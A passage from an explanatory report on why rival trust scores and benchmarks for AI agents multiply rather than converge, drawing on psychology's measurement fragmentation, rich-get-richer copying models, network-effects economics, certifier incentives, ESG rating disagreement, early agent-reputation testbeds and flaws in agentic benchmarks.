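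Some old benchmarks are reused as parts of new measures. In 42.6% of the 445 papers, at least some of the test questions came from an existing benchmark. HOL's trust score also uses Chatbot Arena results as an input. This kind of reuse gives the old measure another user, but it also adds to the number of measures in the field.

### Psychology's toothbrush problem

Psychologists had this problem long before AI researchers did. They call it the toothbrush problem because, as *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) puts it, "no self-respecting psychologist wants to use anyone else's". The paper reports that most measures in the American Psychological Association's research database, which records the tests that each study used, appear only once or twice. A handful appear more than 10,000 times, including the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression and the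 Rosenberg self-esteem scale.

Nearly all the widely used tests come from clinical psychology, but the count doesn't show why clinicians settled on them. Hospitals and research funders may push people towards common measures, which would support the idea that institutional sponsors matter. Or clinicians may have needed to compare patients more than other psychologists did.

The names of psychological tests don't reliably indicate their content. Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Other tests measure the same thing under different names. Researchers who reuse a test often drop questions, add their own or change the scoring, sometimes without reporting it. A count of uses can therefore exaggerate how often researchers use the same measure. It could also exaggerate the reuse of HCS-25 and other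 trust scores that let each user adjust the weights.

Has psychology moved towards common measures over time? To answer this, Elson and colleagues used normalised Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly use is spread. If measure *i* accounts for a share *q*ᵢ of all uses and there are *N* measures in use, the formula is:

*E* = −(*q*₁ log *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ log *q*ₙ) / log *N*

*E* is 100% when four tests each get a quarter of the uses, and about 12% when one test gets 97% and the other three get 1% each. If a field were settling on standards, *E* would fall over time.

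Their paper originally reported that psychology was becoming more fragmented, but they had mistakenly divided by the log of the number of uses instead of the number of measures. The corrected text in *Author Correction* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as "fairly consistently fragmented". *A Fragmented Field* (2025), which combines two of the association's databases covering about 30 years, does report a trend towards greater fragmentation, with thousands of new measures each year. Neither analysis found any move towards agreement, but it is less certain whether fragmentation is increasing.

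Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) defend the variety of measures in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*. They agree that researchers shouldn't vary measures without a reason, but argue that there are often good reasons. A questionnaire may need different wording for children or for speakers of another language. Psychologists hold several theories of psychopathy, and a test built for one theory may miss what is central to another. Using several measures also guards against results that depend on the quirks of a single test. Their best example is general mental ability. Psychologists have made a great many tests of it, and the fact that these tests largely agree is part of the evidence that they measure something real.

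The example is good, but it depends on somebody having given several tests to the same people and compared the results. Without that comparison, adding tests only produces more scores. The point about context applies more easily to agents. A bank and a hospital may well need different trust scores, and one score for everything would probably be worse than ten good ones. It is harder to see what context requires seven scores that are all meant to show a stranger whether an agent is reliable.

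### How copying alone produces a few winners

Users who pay no attention to quality can produce such lopsided use, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that people tried the measures and kept the good ones. The economist Herbert Simon described a suitable model in 1955, and *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) sets out its steps. Applied to measures, the model adds uses one at a time. With probability *p*, the next user creates a new measure. Otherwise, the user picks one past use at random and copies it, so a measure with ten past uses is ten times as likely to be copied as a measure with one. *Memory-cognizant generalization to Simon's random-copying neutral model* (2021) calls such models neutral because no measure is better than any other.

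How many measures would never get a second use? Let *N*₁ be the number of measures with exactly one use after *t* uses in total. The next use adds one to *N*₁ with probability *p*, when somebody creates a measure. It removes one with probability (1 − *p*)*N*₁/*t*, when somebody copies a measure that had only one use. In the long run *N*₁ settles at a constant fraction *c* of *t*, so it must grow by *c* with each use:

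*c* = *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and therefore *c* = *p*/(2 − *p*)

The total number of measures grows by *p* with each use. Dividing *c* by *p* gives the share of measures with exactly one use:

share with one use = 1/(2 − *p*)

If 30% of uses involve a new measure, the share of measures used only once is 1/1.7, or about 59%. The recurrence in *Continuum rich-get-richer processes* (2017) extends the calculation to measures with two or more uses, and gives 17% with exactly two. So about three quarters of measures would have one or two uses even if all were equally good, much as in psychology. The share used once would not fall below half even if people hardly ever created new measures.

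The model also produces a few measures that are used far more than the rest, because the earliest ones can be copied before the others exist. A formula in *Continuum rich-get-richer processes* predicts that after 1,000 uses with *p* = 0.3, the first measure would have about 139 uses, the tenth about 12 and the hundredth about 2.

The company announcements allow a rough check. Counting each builder once per benchmark, the 231 benchmarks had between 441 and 526 uses. (The range arises because the published table stops at five builders.) Dividing 231 by those totals puts *p* between 0.44 and 0.52. With *p* in the middle of that range, copying gives a distribution fairly close to the real one:

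| Builders that highlighted a benchmark | Actual share of benchmarks | Share if builders copied at random (*p* = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 or more | 7.3% | 5.2% |

This is only a rough check, because the model has no upper limit on uses, while a benchmark can have at most 11 builders, and because many of the benchmarks had users before 2025.

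The model fits less well across releases, where 38.5% of benchmarks appeared only once, below the 50% minimum the model allows. This is probably because builders repeat their own earlier choices, while the model treats each use as a new person's choice. The model also predicts more use of older measures, but AIME 2025 ranked first in the year it was published, while MMLU, from 2020, ranked tenth. Benchmarks become less useful once most AI models score near the top, which gives builders a reason to switch regardless of past use. Later versions of the model change how far back users remember, which might account for some of this.

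*Random copying in space* (2011) mentions that neutral models also describe the abundance of tree species in tropical forests and the popularity of American baby names. It then raises the question of whether a good fit means that the model's assumptions hold, and whether a bad fit means that selection is at work. For measures, neither conclusion follows. The fit in the table shows that skewed reuse alone is no evidence that the popular benchmarks are better. It doesn't show that builders ignored quality, because a competition won by the better benchmarks could produce a similar table.

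### What users say they do

Counts don't show why people choose a measure, but interviews can help explain it. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 who had used benchmarks at work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviews predate most of today's agents, so they are best treated as historical evidence.

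The researchers among them were mostly content to use public benchmarks to track progress. People in product and policy jobs used benchmarks to compare models, but often found them inadequate for real decisions because the test tasks differed from the tasks they cared about. Some built their own tests instead. A poor score could rule a model out, but a good one didn't guarantee that anyone would deploy it. Hardy and colleagues explain this with a theory of technology adoption that lists four conditions: people expect the tool to do its job, find it easy enough to use, see others whose opinion matters using it, and have the support they need. They conclude that benchmarks fall short on the first condition.

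Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked a similar question about agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 responses that described an agent in production or a pilot.

None of the 20 teams relied on somebody else's benchmark to evaluate its agent. Fifteen used no benchmark at all and instead compared versions on live users, collected feedback and watched how the agent performed. The other five built their own, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

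The teams gave practical reasons. Regulated industries had little public data, and one team spent months collecting and labelling its own. Another team set up its agent with each client's own tools and local language, so no standard test would fit. Feedback could also be slow. A team whose agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers learned about mistakes only when money was lost or a patient's approval came late.

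Of the 31 survey respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people review the results, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with many using more than one method. With so few answers, the 74% could be off by 15 points in either direction even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and through events for agent developers, and they warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are better evidence of why teams build their own tests than the survey is of how many do.

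### From benchmarks to trust scores

All this evidence concerns measures other than trust scores. The benchmarks in the announcements test what a model can do. According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 addresses bias, harm or safety, such as whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input. Builders usually report results of that kind in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a model, which the count left out. A builder has a commercial reason to publish benchmark results when its model does well. It has much less reason to publish an outsider's trust score for its agent, unless the score is good, so trust scores may spread more slowly than benchmarks, at least through the companies they rate.

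The teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed also had no obvious need for a trust score, because they could watch their agents directly. The survey can't show what outsiders without that access would do. The agents' main users were the company's own employees in 52% of cases, outside customers in 40%, and other software in only about 8%. This suggests that few agents in 2025 mainly served other machines, so there was perhaps not much demand yet for a score that one agent could look up about another.

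The interview findings apply better to trust scores. If people who deploy AI distrust a general benchmark because it doesn't match their task, they have even more reason to distrust a trust score, which combines several general measurements into one number. But they were willing to rule out a model because of a poor result. A score that reliably identified the worst agents could therefore be useful to them even if it was little help in ranking the rest, though few makers advertise their scores for that purpose.

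The seven scores' lack of known users is not strong evidence that they are bad. If trust scores spread like the benchmarks in the table, about 63% of which never get past their first user, we would expect four or five of the seven not to either. None of the seven has, but several came out only in 2026, so there has been less time for anyone to copy them. For trust scores, *p* seems to be close to 1, since almost every documented use is by somebody who made a new score. At that level, nearly all scores would stay with their makers however good they were. The model doesn't explain why *p* is so high, but part of the reason may be that a new measure can do more for its maker's reputation or sales than an old one can.

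## Theories of why people build new measures instead of sharing one

A maker that gave up its own trust score for a rival's would lose the publicity and sales that its score brings. It would gain much in return only if many others used the rival's score too. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1980s, with examples such as telephones, computers and video players.

### When switching pays

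*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses products with network effects, which become more useful to each user as more people use them. The benefit can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Katz and Shapiro add that people find information about popular brands more easily and may take popularity as a sign of quality. A trust score could benefit in all of these ways. For example, a buyer can compare more agents if more of them have the score.

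In their model, a product is worth *r* + *v*(*y*) to a buyer, where *r* is its basic value and *v*(*y*) is the extra value from having *y* expected users. A much simpler model shows when a maker would swap its own metric for a shared one. The maker earns *b* from its own metric (in publicity, sales or a favourable ranking), pays *c* to switch, and gains *v* for each of the *n* other users of the shared metric. It switches when

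*v* × *n* > *b* + *c*

For example, if *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, the maker switches only if there are more than 10 other users. If a sponsor's requirement makes the shared metric worth an extra 4, the condition becomes 0.5 × *n* + 4 > 5, and more than 2 other users are enough.

With these numbers, seven makers would never settle on one score by themselves, because even if six had switched, the seventh would gain 3 and give up 5. With the sponsor's requirement, all seven would be better off sharing, but none would want to switch first, because the first would gain only 4 and give up 5. If the requirement were worth more than 5, each maker would switch whatever the others did.

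Expectations also affect whether makers share a measure. Twelve makers with no sponsor would each gain slightly from sharing, because 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, but each will switch only if it expects the other eleven to switch. Katz and Shapiro find the same effect in their market, where buyers who expect one seller to dominate will pay more for its product, and it then dominates. The maker of a new score therefore has a reason to call it the industry's standard before anyone has adopted it.

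Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry can't get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available if firms have identical preferences and complete information, but that it can if information is incomplete. To see why, suppose the twelve makers decide in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones did. If eleven have switched, the twelfth will too. The eleventh can work this out, so it switches if the first ten have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier maker, so all twelve switch. But if they suspect that just one of them is too attached to its own score to switch, each can count on only ten other users, and nobody switches.

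In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), users move to a new standard gradually, and those who switch early bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Those still on the old standard can later be stranded. Farrell and Saloner also show that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. A company that gave its trust score away for a year might therefore gain a lasting advantage over a better score that came out later.

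The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that this literature overstates the problem because ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects. The owner of a shared score could, for instance, pay the first few makers to switch and recover the money from later users. That might well work, although makers who were paid to switch wouldn't count as independent adopters. The owner would also need money to spend and some confidence that later users will come, and that confidence may be hard to justify for a score nobody has validated.

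### Large makers, small makers and converters

In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with rivals' products, because compatibility lets smaller rivals share their advantage. Small and little-known firms tend to favour it. Even if the firms could pay each other to cooperate, they might fail to agree on a standard that would benefit society, because part of the benefit would go to customers rather than the firms.

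A common standard needs everyone's consent, so one firm can block it. Suppose compatibility would reduce a large firm's profit by 1 and raise a small firm's by 5. The large firm will refuse unless the small one pays it more than 1. But one firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's machines, and IBM didn't have to redesign anything.

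HOL chose adapters for HCS-25, and uses that word for the parts that convert other platforms' ratings. Hood's common format needs more cooperation, because credit bureaus would have to issue their scores in it. Experian announced its own score instead, as Katz and Shapiro would expect of a company with a strong reputation. But one announcement is weak evidence for their theory, and Experian may never have considered Hood's draft.

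Adapters also work less well for scores than for software. When a software adapter fails, the program crashes or gives the wrong output, and somebody notices. If the inputs to a score adapter measure unrelated things, there is no such sign of failure.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how firms can achieve compatibility by adopting a standard independently, negotiating one in a standards body, following a leader, or using converters. It treats multi-homing, where a user supports several systems at once, as an alternative to a converter. Multi-homing is easy with trust scores because an agent's developer can display five of them side by side, so there is less pressure to agree on one.

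### What certifiers choose to reveal

A company that sells assessments must also decide how much of its findings to publish. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that examines sellers who know their own quality and reports to buyers who don't. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

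A simple example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If the certifier publishes exact results for a flat fee, its best fee is 25. Developers with agents above 50 pay it. The others sell their agents without a certificate for 25, the average quality of that group. Since half the developers pay, the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per agent. Now suppose the certifier gives the same stamp to every agent that meets a very low standard, and buyers assume that an agent without the stamp is worthless. Agents with the stamp sell for about 50, so nearly all developers will pay almost 50 for it. The certifier earns about four times as much, although the stamp gives buyers almost no information.

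Labels on other products fit this pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers withhold detail, notes that Underwriters Laboratories gives participating firms pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential, while the technology site CNET publishes numerical ratings. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, whereas the EnergyGuide label, compulsory for large appliances, gives exact energy use and expected cost. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) use a different argument to reach the similar conclusion that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

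A pass mark can still be useful despite these results. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose how good to make their products, and a certifier encourages them to raise quality, though not as far as they would if buyers could see it for themselves. The certifier's best policy in this model ranges from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure. DeMarzo and colleagues add that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard.

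This theory concerns certifiers whose customers are the sellers. It fits AIUC-1, which doesn't rank its holders, better than it fits the seven trust scores, most of which are detailed numbers. Detailed numbers make sense if the maker wants to impress the people who choose agents, or sell to them. Lizzeri's result suggests that makers would replace the numbers with badges if they began charging developers for scores.

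Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, which might favor having seven scores. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, give a reason to doubt this. In their model of credit ratings, the issuer of an asset can collect several ratings and publish only the best. The issuer gains little from this when the asset is simple, because the agencies more or less agree, but it benefits when the asset is complex enough for their ratings to differ.

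The effect can be large even if every rater is honest. Suppose an agent deserves a score of 70, and seven raters make independent errors that follow a bell curve and average out to zero. The highest of the seven scores will be about 73 on average if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 90 if the standard deviation is 15. A buyer could allow for this only if they knew that the developer had picked one score out of seven.

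Agents are complex, and their raters don't try to measure the same things, so developers probably have plenty of room to shop for a favorable score. This gives them a reason to welcome new scores, because each one is another chance of a good result. A registry that published every score an agent received would remove much of that advantage without reducing the number of scores.

### Numbers as a defence

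A number can also protect the people who produce it. Porter (1995), in the history *Trust in Numbers*, uses examples from accounting, insurance and civil engineering to argue that groups turn to impersonal numbers in response to outside pressure, and that the drive to quantify does not come naturally from science. In this account, numbers matter most where elites are weak, people are suspicious of private negotiation, and trust is scarce. An engineer whose judgement everybody accepts has little need of a formula, but one who faces hostile politicians can use it to argue that anybody following the same rules would have reached the same answer.

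*Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) associates objectivity with pluralism and democracy as well as distrust, so pressure for numbers doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. But it can make methods more complicated. According to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, battles within the American federal bureaucracy led to ever more elaborate forms of cost-benefit analysis. The review also describes a contradiction in such fields, where practitioners know about the errors and pitfalls while the public sees perfect objectivity.

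Companies that sell AI agents face this sort of pressure from customers, insurers and regulators, and a trust score gives them something to show. Porter's account better explains why they want a number than why they want their own. A company's score for its own product is a poor defence, because critics can suspect that it chose a flattering formula. An outsider's score would be more convincing, but it might be unfavourable. Porter's account also suggests that a mechanical rule should protect the people who use it better than private judgement would. If so, AURA's undisclosed formula and AIRQ's "editorial judgment" are disadvantages, even if the judgement behind them is good.

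Sociologists call the comparison of different things by a common metric "commensuration", and they study it partly as a form of power. Whoever sets the weights in a trust score decides which sacrifices are acceptable. With *AgentAudit*'s weights, an agent can make up for losing almost two points on security by gaining one on tool correctness. People sometimes refuse such trades by insisting that one thing can't be measured against another. *AgentAudit*'s cap on agents with very poor security is a partial refusal of this kind.

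Makers also find it hard to merge their scores for a technical reason. In the National Academies' workshop chapter *Measurement in the Social Sciences*, George Bohrnstedt observes that the indicators in an index often determine the thing measured instead of just reflecting it. A thermometer reading reflects the temperature, and a second thermometer should give about the same reading. But if trustworthiness is defined as whatever mixture of security, solvency and uptime a maker has chosen, then a maker that drops solvency is measuring something different. Two makers with different mixtures can't settle their disagreement by collecting more data. They have to negotiate, which is how Bohrnstedt describes the standardisation of measures in general.

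People may stop noticing a measure once it becomes standard. Timmermans and Epstein (2010), in a review of the sociology of standards, call standards ubiquitous but underappreciated tools for organising social life. Few people, for example, think about the definition of a kilogram when they buy potatoes. If a trust score became standard, people might use it without explaining why they had chosen it. That would be a sign of success but also a danger, because errors in a score that nobody re-examines can last a long time.

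### The case for many measures

Failing to share a measure may be the right outcome if people don't yet agree on what makes an agent trustworthy. An early standard could fix attention on whatever was easiest to measure in 2026, and Farrell and Saloner's work shows how hard it can be to leave an inferior standard. This argument, like Iliescu and colleagues' defence of variety in psychology, holds only if somebody compares the measures.

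A more radical objection is that even a mature field shouldn't have a single trust score. Tomašev and colleagues draw on contingency theory, the idea that no organisational structure is best in all circumstances, to argue that oversight should depend on the task. Someone who delegates a mathematical proof can have a computer check it, and hardly needs to trust the agent that wrote it. Open-ended research takes a lot of work to check, so it calls for either a more trustworthy agent or intensive supervision. Oversight should also depend on whether a mistake can be undone, since a user can discard a badly drafted email but may never recover a deleted database.

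*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system for online marketplaces where agents do software work. In its example, two agents compete to audit a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, for a service that handles $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate and ten security tasks. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with success rates of 88% and 85%. If a buyer pooled all the tasks, α would win with a success rate of at least 90%, against β's 87%. But only automated scanners checked α's security work, while human experts reviewed β's.

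Chishti and colleagues would give each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. A card records the agent's success rate, how recent its work is, and how rigorously that work was checked. For the audit, the marketplace would ignore the debugging cards and favour β. It could reject α or ask it for a larger deposit, which α would lose if it did the job badly. The records behind the cards would have cryptographic proofs on a blockchain. Chishti and colleagues argue that signed logs alone aren't enough, because a signature shows that a record is authentic but doesn't stop the operator from deleting other records.

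The example is persuasive about this particular choice, but the more finely a marketplace divides work into separate cards, the less data it has on each agent in each category. The margin of error on α's debugging success rate, based on 500 tasks, is about 2 percentage points either way, while the margin on β's success rate, based on 30 audits, is about 13. An agent that moves into a new category starts with no record there, a cold-start problem that Chishti and colleagues list among the open questions.

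They also haven't settled how to measure the strength of a check. They rank expert adversarial review above automated tests, and automated tests above static analysis (examining code without running it). But the marketplace has to weight the results to combine them on one card, and a ranking doesn't show whether one expert review is worth three automated tests or thirty, so the weights within each card are arbitrary too.

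Whether one score is enough depends largely on how well performance on one kind of task predicts performance on another. If agents that were good at debugging were usually good at auditing too, a single score would lose little information and draw on much more evidence. Chishti and colleagues say in *AgentReputation* that competence doesn't reliably transfer. This is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual proposal and includes no data on the question.

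Separate records would still require marketplaces to agree on names for types of work and levels of checking, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that no standard vocabulary exists. But makers might agree on a shared format more easily than on a shared score, since each could keep its own metric and the income from it. This would remove *b* from the switching model, so with the same *c* and *v*, a maker would need more than 4 other users instead of more than 10.

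### What the theories predict

Several of these theories could be true at once, but researchers can test each one by comparing scores, using a public registry or studying the history of older metrics.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | A metric spreads quickly once a sponsor or a large group commits to it, and makers with many users resist common formats | Many makers drop their own metrics with no sponsor and no obvious leader |
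| Certifiers' incentives | Raters paid by developers issue badges, and other raters publish detailed scores | Raters paid by developers routinely publish exact, unfavourable results |
| Ratings shopping | Scores differ widely for the same agent, and developers display the highest | Developers display low scores as readily as high ones |
| Defence against pressure | People adopt a metric after a scandal or a threat of regulation, even if nobody has validated it | Most adopters face little outside pressure |
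| Dependence on context | Records for a specific task predict failures in that task better than a general score does | A general score predicts failures about equally well |

Network effects and outside pressure will often be hard to tell apart, because a scandal can lead a regulator to require a metric. They may be easier to distinguish when the requirement ends. A maker that has already switched can't recover *c*, so in the example it will stay with the shared metric as long as there are more than 6 other users (0.5 × *n* > 3). If network effects explain its choice, a metric with more users than that should survive the loss of its sponsor, such as a large mortgage buyer in the case of credit scores, and a smaller one should collapse. If people adopted the metric to protect themselves from criticism, they should keep it for as long as the criticism lasts, however few others use it.

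## Comparisons and re-tests of rival scores

Computer scientists have designed trust scores for software agents since the mid-1990s. The early agents were mostly simulated traders, file-sharing programs and network devices, far simpler than today's, but their scores had a similar purpose, which was to help one party decide whether to deal with another it didn't know. Rival formulas multiplied, and in the 2000s researchers began to test them against each other.

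### A trust score made from two counts

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one of the best-known formulas. It needs only two numbers for each agent: *r*, the count of good outcomes so far, and *s*, the count of bad ones. The score is the expected chance that the next outcome will be good:

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8. A newcomer gets 1/2, which counts as neutral. An agent with one success and no failures gets 2/3, so one lucky deal can't produce a perfect score.

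The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the record. For the agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one, the curve is wide, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 70 good outcomes and ten bad ones, the score rises only to 0.87, but the standard deviation falls to 0.04. Buyers can tell a well-tested agent from a barely tested one by the counts, but not by the score alone.

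Two buyers can pool their experience by adding their counts. If one has seen seven good outcomes and one bad, and the other two good and four bad, the pooled score is 10/16, or about 0.63. A buyer can also discount a witness's report according to the witness's own record, and a report from a witness with no record adds nothing. Suppose a witness with eight good outcomes and no bad ones reports seven good and one bad for another agent. The report then counts as about 3.1 good outcomes and 0.4 bad, which gives a score of 0.74.

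A score can also give less weight to old behaviour. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, each outcome loses a tenth of its weight whenever a newer one arrives. An agent with 100 successes followed by five failures would score about 0.58, compared with 0.94 without forgetting. Discounting old outcomes matters for AI agents because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

The beta formula avoids the arbitrary component weights of most current trust scores, but only because someone else has already decided whether each outcome was good. It also relies on honest feedback. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying. The formula would also have rated these two sellers highly, and discounting wouldn't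 have helped, because each had a good record as a witness for the other.

### A contest between rival models

In *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*, Fullam, Klos and colleagues wrote that the number of trust models was growing "without unified direction or benchmarks", and they designed a simulated market to compare them. Each contestant is an art appraiser who can value paintings using its own judgement or pay rivals for help. The simulation sets how good each contestant's judgement is. Contestants can also buy opinions about which rivals are worth asking. They earn more for more accurate valuations, and the one with the most money at the end wins.

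Research teams entered agents in three international competitions, in 2006, 2007 and 2008. The University of Southampton won the first two, as its *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition* (2007) reported. Murillo, Muñoz and their colleagues won in 2008 with Uno2008, which combined a trust model with a strategy for deciding when to stay with familiar appraisers and when to look for new ones.

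The main weakness of the ART contest was that the final bank balance didn't show whether a contestant had won by judging its rivals well or by managing its money well. ART's organisers later observed that the most successful entrants had concentrated less on trust than on how to invest their earnings.

The result of a single game also depends on who else is playing. *Finding an Evolutionarily Stable Strategy in Agent Reputation and Trust* argues that one game among all 16 entrants can't settle which strategy is best, because the winner's strategy may do badly once many others have copied it. In one set of simulations, the 2007 champion's strategy spread to only six of the 16 agents. A trust score could similarly work while few people use it and stop working once many do, since agents' developers have little reason to game a score that few people consult.

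### Changing the buyer changes the winner

*Decision making matters* (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013) argues that the problem was not limited to tests based on art appraisal. A trust model produces scores, but most models didn't specify how to act on them. Organisers of earlier tests had added their own rule, usually to pick the agent with the highest score, and assumed that this was fair if every model got the same rule.

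Jelenc and colleagues tested the assumption with five well-known models, including the beta model. They simulated 100 agents of varying quality, some of whom lied about the others, and let a buyer deal with them for 500 rounds. In one version, the buyer always chose the most trusted agent. In the other, it chose at random, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be picked. They repeated each run 30 times.

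The ranking of the five models changed with the rule. At the middle setting for what counted as a satisfactory deal, a model by Yu, Singh and Sycara earned the buyer the most under the first rule, and EigenTrust, a model for file-sharing networks, earned the most under the second. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs in the same order, was −0.2. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on four of the ten pairs of models. At the other two settings, tau was 0.5 and −0.1.

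A buyer's choices determine what evidence the model gets next. A buyer who always returns to the current favourite earns more but finds out little about the other agents, so its scores are less accurate than those of a buyer who spreads its business around. Jelenc and colleagues therefore built the Alpha testbed, which can give every model identical evidence and check directly whether its scores put the agents in the right order. Even when they measured accuracy in the two-rule experiment, the rankings agreed only moderately, with tau between 0.4 and 0.6.

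This comparison shows that the result of a fair-looking test can depend on a detail that nobody reports. It covered one scenario with five models, so it doesn't show which model is best. The researchers knew the right answer because they had set each simulated agent's true quality themselves, an advantage that comparisons of real agents lack.

### What became of the shared tests

The tests multiplied much as the models had. In 2013, Jelenc and colleagues listed five alternatives to the ART testbed, for online markets, wireless sensors, file sharing and more general settings, and then added their own. Some of the reasons for building new tests were good. One alternative, TREET, is a simulated marketplace. Its designers had shown that dishonest agents could easily defeat several respected trust systems, and they wanted a platform better suited than ART to testing one system at a time.

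ART got outside use because rival teams entered the competitions. The Alpha testbed seems to have had much less. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, last checked its code repository in April 2023, the project had one star and two copies made by other users, and nobody had updated the code since 2020. Those counts miss anyone who downloaded the code from the university's website, but Alpha evidently didn't become a standard, even though it was public and had a sound argument behind it.

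The beta model did better. Other researchers included it in their comparisons, and Travos, another of the five models, was built on the same distribution. Anyone could compute it from two counts, without joining a platform or asking permission. But most of the researchers who used it wanted a baseline for a new model of their own, and Jelenc and colleagues note that researchers' own models often win the tests they design. So the beta model reached the second rung of the ladder, where outsiders run a measure, partly because researchers were making so many new measures.

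Today's agent designers draw on this work only in part, according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026), a research agenda for AI in buildings and cities, which adds that "fast-moving fields often rediscover before they read". Some designers do read the earlier work, and much has changed since 2002, but the maker of a new score could still learn from ART that the competitor with the best overall result may not have the best measure of trust.

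### When raters score the same companies

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Several agencies rate the same large companies, so researchers can compare their ratings directly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings from six prominent agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation between Moody's and Standard & Poor's corporate bond ratings is above 0.9.

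The disagreement between raters had three sources. Differences in measurement, or how raters assess a given item, accounted for 56% of it. For example, one rater might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope, or which items raters include, such as lobbying, accounted for 38%. Differences in weight, or how much each item counts, accounted for only 6%.

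The same method would work for agent trust scores. Suppose one rater gives an agent 80 for security and 90 for uptime and averages them, for a total of 85. Another gives it 60 for security, 90 for uptime and 30 for solvency, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 63. The gap is 22 points. One way to divide it is to change the first rater's method one step at a time:

| Step | Total | Change |
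|---|---|---|
| The first rater's score | 85 | |
| Use the second rater's figure for security (measurement) | 75 | −10 |
| Weight security and uptime in the ratio 5 to 3 (weight) | 71.25 | −3.75 |
| Add solvency at a weight of 0.2 (scope) | 63 | −8.25 |

The exact split depends on the order of the steps, but the exercise shows what the raters would have to agree on to close the gap. If they agreed only on weights, most of it would remain.

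The ESG result suggests that makers of trust scores pay too much attention to weights. HOL and Collibra let users adjust the weights, but if agent scores resemble ESG ratings, this addresses only the smallest source of disagreement. Scope probably matters more for current trust scores than for ESG ratings. For instance, VIZI covers money in a wallet while AIRQ covers security, so the two may share hardly any components.

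Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that viewed a company favourably overall tended to score it well in individual categories too. Components that should be separate can therefore share the same bias. This is a particular worry for a method like *AgentAudit*, where one language model judges several modules of the same run.

Bond raters agree with each other much more than raters of corporate sustainability do, because they have used broadly similar financial accounts for decades and are trying to predict one event, default, that everyone can later observe. Sustainability raters have no such event to predict. Makers of trust scores for AI agents could have one if they agreed on which failures to count and somebody collected the records.

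### Errors in the tests beneath the scores

Many trust scores depend on benchmarks, so errors in a benchmark can carry over into the score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for tests of agents. An agent should be able to do the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure, and the grader should award a pass if and only if the agent did the task.

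They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. Seven failed on task design, seven failed on grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The errors could distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

The simplest case is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes by leaving the booking unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored 35%.

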